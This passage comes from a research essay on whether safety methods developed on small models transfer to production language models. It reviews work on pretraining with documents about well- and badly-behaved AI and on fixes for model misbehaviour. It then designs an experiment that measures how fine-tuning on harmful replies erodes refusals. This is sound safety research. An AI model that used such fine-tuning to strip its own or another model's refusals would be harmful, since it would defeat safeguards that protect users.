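In the few published cases where laboratories moved a safety method from research models towards production, methods developed on models close to production models have held up better. None of these cases isolates the effect of pretraining length.

OpenAI tested Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents on a model the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340M tokens about well-behaved AI, another on 340M tokens about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. The copies ranked in the expected order on the original two-choice questions, but the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The copies trained on good and bad documents scored similarly on all but two of the chat tests, and on one of those two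 the copy trained on bad documents did better. The three copies' average scores on the agent tests did not differ significantly.

The method therefore carried over only to questions close to its training documents. But Tice and colleagues had not tested realistic agentic tasks, so their 6.9B model might not have shown the benefit there either. OpenAI also used about a sixteenth as many synthetic tokens as Tice and colleagues did in their main run and, unlike them, added reasoning training. Any of these differences could explain the weaker result.

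Another method failed to transfer from much smaller models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), had Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents worked with a 0.5B teacher and a 4B student. The team scored each method by

recovered gap = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

where each term is accuracy on the test. One method scored 0.78. When the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the weak labels, and on production data those preferences were too faint to help. The team suspects that it asked for them in the wrong way, as a one-token choice between two replies. It did not report trying its best method, which had scored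 0.97, on Sonnet 4.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that fixes Claude had found for ten kinds of misbehaviour still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones used to develop them. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 developed a fix directly on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The fix closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. This second test shows that automated research can work on a production-grade model, but it does not show that a fix found on a small model will transfer to one. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

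*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the problem because its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 and their base models. Training on 3M tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in fictional scenarios as much as training on 85M tokens of examples closer to the test. In a Haiku-sized model, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it also changed other parts of safety training over the same period. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

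### A worked experiment at three pretraining lengths

None of these comparisons varies pretraining length and then measures refusals, forgetting and unlearning in the same models. A 1B model is small enough to make such an experiment feasible. The table estimates training compute as C ≈ 6ND and assumes that each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Tokens per parameter | Pretraining tokens | Operations | GPU-hours |
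|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20B | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | about 80 |
| 200 | 200B | 1.2 × 10²¹ | about 830 |
| 2,000 | 2T | 1.2 × 10²² | about 8,300 |

All three models can branch from one run with a constant learning rate, a fixed data mixture and no repeated text. The branches start at 16B, 196B and 1,996B tokens, and each lowers the learning rate to zero over 4B tokens. Sharing the run brings the total to about 8,400 GPU-hours.

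Developers usually anneal for longer in longer runs. To separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of more time at low learning rates, two extra branches should anneal for the last fifth of the run, which is 40B tokens for the middle length and 400B for the longest. These branches add about 1,800 GPU-hours.

Each seed repeats the whole run with new starting weights and a new data order. Suppose the difference between two training lengths has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, about the variation Lu and colleagues found between repeats of one test. The 95% confidence interval would be about ±11 points with three seeds and ±5.6 with five. Five seeds would take about 51,000 GPU-hours.

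Every model then gets the same safety examples in the same order, mixed with ordinary instructions. The researchers tune the learning rate for each model, save checkpoints often, and pick the one where the model refuses, say, 90% of harmful test requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. If the 20B-token model can't reach that standard, they lower it for all the models. Three tests follow, each on a fresh copy:

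- **Refusals.** Fine-tune one copy on harmless instructions and another on harmful replies. Compare the refusals lost when the models have learned the new data equally well, and have people check a sample of the replies.
- **Forgetting.** At the same points, measure how much the loss on unseen pretraining text has risen.
- **Unlearning.** Remove invented biographies planted in the pretraining data. Compare what remains, using reworded questions, when the models have lost the same amount of other knowledge.

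The people in the biographies should be split at random into two groups. Each biography in the "recurring" group appears once per billion tokens, so the three models see it about 20, 200 and 2,000 times. Each biography in the "recent" group appears 20 times in the last 20B tokens before a model is finished, with different people for each length. Because the facts share weights, learning one can affect another, which König and colleagues call interference. Keeping the biographies unrelated and a tiny share of the data should limit it.

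| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Refusals lost are about equal at every length | For this recipe, a model at 20 tokens per parameter can stand in for one at 2,000, within the margin of error |
| Losses grow with length, even with 4B tokens of annealing | Longer pretraining makes refusals more fragile, and briefly trained research models understate the risk |
| Losses grow only when annealing also gets longer | Time at low learning rates is the likely cause |
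| Losses shrink with length | Longer pretraining protects refusals, and briefly trained research models overstate the risk |
| Lengths differ after equal steps but not after equal learning | Long-trained models mainly learn the new data sooner |
| Pretraining loss rises more in longer runs, but refusal losses do not | General forgetting is a poor guide to the loss of safety training |
| Only the recurring biographies become harder to unlearn | Repetition matters more than length itself |
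| Both groups become harder to unlearn | Length matters beyond repetition |
| Results change from 20 to 200 but not from 200 to 2,000 | Research models at 200 tokens per parameter may be enough |

If longer pretraining protects refusals, greater capability could be the reason. Comparing the 2T-token model with a larger compute-optimal model that has the same pretraining loss would help test this. If the larger model keeps its refusals equally well, capability becomes the more likely explanation.

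The experiment would still cover only one model size and one training recipe. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, training compute grows with the square of model size, so repeating just the two shorter training lengths at 7B would take about 45,000 GPU-hours per seed.

### What a safety paper should report about its base model

Most of these facts fit on one line. If the developer has not published one of them, the paper should say so, because readers may otherwise assume the model is typical.

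| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model and checkpoint, with total and active parameters | Ratios for mixture-of-experts models depend on which count is used |
| Pretraining tokens, including midtraining, and how many are unique | Gives tokens per parameter and shows how often text was repeated |
| Peak and final learning rate, and length of annealing | A checkpoint from mid-run may forget less than a finished model |
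| Optimiser and weight decay | Both affect how the model responds to fine-tuning |
| Data mixture, filtering and any change late in training | The last text a model sees can affect how well it keeps refusals |
| Any distillation from another model | Each token may carry more information than in ordinary pretraining |
| Post-training before the experiment began | Base and finished models can react differently to the same data |
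| Number of independent pretraining runs | Repeating only the fine-tuning misses variation between base models |
| Pretraining loss and general ability, before and after modification | Helps to separate a safety effect from weakness or damage |
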